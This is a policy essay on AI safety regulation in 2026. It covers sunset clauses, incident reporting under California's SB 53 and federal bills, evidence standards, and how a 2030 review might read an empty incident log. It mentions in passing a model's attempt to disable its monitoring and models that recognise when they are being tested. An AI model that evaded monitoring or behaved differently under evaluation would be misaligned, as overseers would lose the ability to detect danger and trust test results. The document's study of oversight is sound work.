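
The embedded evaluators would help a later reviewer most, because they could see failures and blocked attempts that a company had decided not to report. None of the five is an expiry date or a review of whether the law is still needed.

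Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. If the new model causes no trouble, that won't show whether the extra two months mattered.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would cover, and other people have reasons to be wary of the company's proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft bill the company had been circulating leaked in October, and that safety advocates complained it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

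OpenAI's proposal for federal rules has a different weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies the replacement of state laws "far more fully than the measurement methods" and other parts the system would depend on. A law written this way could block state rules immediately but leave no way to tell, five years later, whether the federal rules had worked.

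### Which AI laws expire

Few of these measures have a sunset clause, and most of the clauses that do exist end only one part of a law:

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What expires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Nothing, but reviews are due |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | In force | The whole act, on July 1, 2027 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced in 2025 | A federal testing program, after seven years |
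| Great American AI Act | Draft from June 2026 | A ban on certain state AI laws, after three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Emergency orders, after 45 or 90 days |

Utah's act is the only enacted law in the table that expires automatically, as Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) confirms. It requires people in licensed professions, such as accountants and psychologists, to disclose when a client is dealing with generative AI, and it isn't about frontier models. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire in May 2025. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the date to 2027.

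A one-year term is too short to learn much. Utah's legislators had to decide on an extension in early 2025, when the act had been in force for less than a year. They would have had little evidence about its effects even if someone had collected it from the first day.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, introduced by a Republican and a Democratic senator, combines a sunset clause with a plan for gathering evidence. Formally the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), it would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, partly by having experts try to defeat their safeguards. Developers that didn't take part could not release their systems. Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight, then update the recommendation every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

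This bill also counts attempts as incidents, so a model's failed attempt to disable its monitoring would be recorded. But it defines losing control so broadly that the term includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction," even a chatbot answering in English after a user asks for French. California's definition may produce no entries, while this one could produce millions, most of them trivial. The bill would be more useful if it ranked incidents by how much they raised the probability of serious harm, as the nuclear regulator does with precursors.

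Its sunset clause would also end the wrong part, the tests. If Congress missed the deadline, legislators would lose the evidence they needed to decide whether to restart them.

Something similar happened on September 30, 2025, when Congress let a 2015 law lapse as the federal government shut down. The law protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks, and Congress revived it about six weeks later. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, would extend that law through fiscal year 2035.

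The same draft would have stopped states from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models for three years. Under this sunset clause, opponents of state regulation would have to persuade Congress to renew the ban. Bullock still thought the ban too sweeping, because nobody could be sure which state laws it covered. The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower, but the sponsors' summary gives no end date for it. Even without either ban, though, comparing states with and without their own laws would be a poor test of those laws. A developer usually offers the same model in every state and is likely to apply the same precautions everywhere, so states without their own laws also benefit from California's.

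The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders raise the problem of quiet periods on a small scale. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a fresh finding of danger. A model that is switched off for 90 days will do no harm in that time, so the fresh finding should depend on whether the developer has fixed the fault or new tests show that the model is safe. The bill points in this direction, since it would require each order to state the conditions for lifting it.

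### How much evidence to wait for

Legislators have disagreed about AI rules partly because they disagree about what counts as evidence. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that SB 1047 required extensive testing, a way to shut models down, and incident reports within 72 hours. Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."

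He then appointed an expert group, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) led to SB 53, which AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the "weaker sequel" to the bill he had vetoed. The report accepted that policy should rest on evidence, but it counted forecasts, experiments and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do enormous damage.

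*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high standard of proof can delay action indefinitely, as it did when tobacco and fossil fuel companies kept asking for more research. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and decide what to publish. Researchers also find it easier to study some harms than others, so a legislature that waits for solid proof will neglect dangers that are hard to measure. The paper recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, incident reporting and access for outside researchers.

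Others fear that lawmakers will lock in the wrong rules by acting too early. In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge argued that a society can easily change a technology while it is new but doesn't yet know what it will do, and that by the time the effects are clear, change is expensive. A law written around GPT-2 in 2019 would probably have concentrated on fake news and spam, and would have missed agents that break into computers. A rule can also be hard to remove once companies have hired people to comply with it. Collingridge's problem doesn't by itself favor waiting, since waiting has drawbacks too. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions dealing with AI to that of Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*.

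The two sides disagree less about reporting than about other requirements. A bad reporting rule takes up some staff time, and legislators can correct it after a few years of reports, but a bad technical requirement can keep a useful model off the market or force every company to adopt a method that stops working. The evidence-first argument is therefore stronger for reporting rules, outside testing and whistleblower protection than for detailed instructions about how to build models.

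However, reporting alone is not enough if the danger is severe and irreversible, because a legislature that waits for reports of the first catastrophe will act too late. SB 53's reporting rules cover hardly anything that would happen before such a catastrophe.

### Whether rules need accidents

Many safety laws followed accidents, and some people conclude that small AI accidents are needed to produce rules before a large one happens. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot." If this view is right, safeguards that prevent small accidents also prevent the public alarm that would lead to rules against large ones.

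Thalidomide is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Around 1960, doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave the drug to pregnant women for nausea, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The United States had only about 17 cases, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. Congress strengthened the country's drug rules in 1962, even though it could have taken the low American number as proof that they were already strict enough. Americans could see what Kelsey had prevented by looking at other countries. But the accident still happened in those countries, and an accident with a single frontier model used worldwide may not leave any unaffected country to learn from the others.

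In 2026, a credible demonstration of what an AI model could do changed minds about AI policy without an accident, before the Hugging Face break-in. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington after April, when Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos had unprecedented hacking ability. Trahan wrote that this announcement had persuaded her to support a federal bill.

Alarm doesn't reliably produce good rules. In June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that, whether or not the danger justified this, officials had to improvise with powers that were not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. A law passed in a calmer year would probably have worked better.

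Another possible explanation for the preparedness paradox is that people are willing to value prevention, but those in charge of it don't tell them what it achieved. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues support this. An AI regulator could therefore try publishing a few well-documented cases each year, explaining what someone tried to do, which safeguard stopped it, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

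Better publicity can solve only part of the problem. California's confidentiality rules prevent much of it, sometimes for good reason, because a detailed account of a failed attack can help the next attacker. A regulator also has an interest in reporting its own success, as did the officials who credited the year 2000 repairs for a quiet January. If a safeguard works mostly by deterrence, there may be no case to describe. Publicity can correct people who underrate a known danger, but a reviewer who doesn't know how large the danger is needs better data.

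### A 2030 review that finds no critical incidents

Suppose that in January 2030 a committee reviews a law like SB 53 that has been in force for four years. The file contains no reports of critical safety incidents, and a member proposes repeal.

The committee first needs to consider how many incidents it should have expected. The definition mostly covers disasters, which would be rare even if the hazard were real. Suppose the committee starts with a 50 percent belief that the hazard is real, and that a real hazard would cause one such disaster every 20 years without the law, or 0.2 in four years. If the law prevents half of them, the expected number is 0.1, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. Four years without a disaster should therefore lower the committee's belief from 50 percent to about 47.5 percent.

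A member who forgets about the law would use 0.2 and arrive at 45 percent. For very rare disasters, forgetting the law is therefore a smaller mistake than expecting to settle the question in four years. The empty file is fairly good evidence that disasters were not happening every few months under the law. It provides almost no support for repeal, and no evidence that the law prevented anything.

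**Blocked attempts.** The committee would learn much more if developers had to report serious attempts as well as disasters. Suppose one serious attempt in 20 would succeed without safeguards. A real hazard would then produce about one attempt a year, or four by the time of the review. If the log is complete and empty, the committee's belief in the hazard should fall to about 2 percent, and it would have a good case for loosening the law. If deterrence and poor monitoring keep half the attempts off the log, an empty log should lower that belief only to about 12 percent.

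If the log instead contains six well-documented attempts, the hazard is real, but the committee still has to ask whether the law is keeping the safeguards in place. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily before the law required it. They might keep their filters after repeal, in which case the law adds little even though the danger is serious. Or competition might lead them to weaken the filters once they no longer had to justify changes in public.

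SB 53 partly sets up a comparison that could help show whether its extra duties for large developers make a difference. Smaller frontier developers must report critical incidents but don't have to publish a safety framework or send summaries of internal risks. Suppose the law also made both groups report precursors, and that in four years six large developers had none while three smaller ones had three in total. The smaller companies would account for a third of the company-years. If the extra duties made no difference and every company faced the same risk, the chance that all three precursors would happen at smaller companies would be (1/3)³, or about 4 percent.

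That would be a reason to keep the extra duties and perhaps extend them. It would not be proof, because smaller companies may have fewer security staff, and attackers may have moved to them because the large ones were better protected. If both groups had the same low rate, the committee could consider dropping the extra duties for a few large companies first, while keeping the reporting rule for everyone so it could see the effect.

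Even a good four-year safety record describes models that developers may have retired by 2030. Suppose the number of incidents that would happen without the law doubles every year as models improve. If there would be one in the first year, there would be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 over the first four years and 16 in the fifth. A law that expired on its fourth anniversary would therefore end just before a year with more potential incidents than the previous four combined.

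The legislature could instead end a duty when the models it covers stop being dangerous. For example, developers could drop a model's safeguard against biological weapons once independent testers had shown that the model, with its safeguards off, offers no meaningful help in making such weapons, or that the same help is freely available elsewhere. A much more capable model would start with the full set of duties, whatever its predecessors' record. The committee in 2030 might then release the models of 2026 from most of the law and keep it for the newest ones, without deciding whether AI in general is safe.

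The condition has to be measurable. A September 2026 appeal in the files of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on AI companies to agree on a slower pace until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. The aim is reasonable, but experts could honestly disagree about whether it had been met. Tests are more definite, although some recent models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested.

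An expiry condition that is never met would also make the law permanent by accident. The legislature could guard against this with a clause requiring a review every two years of the tests, the incident definition and the blocked attempts.
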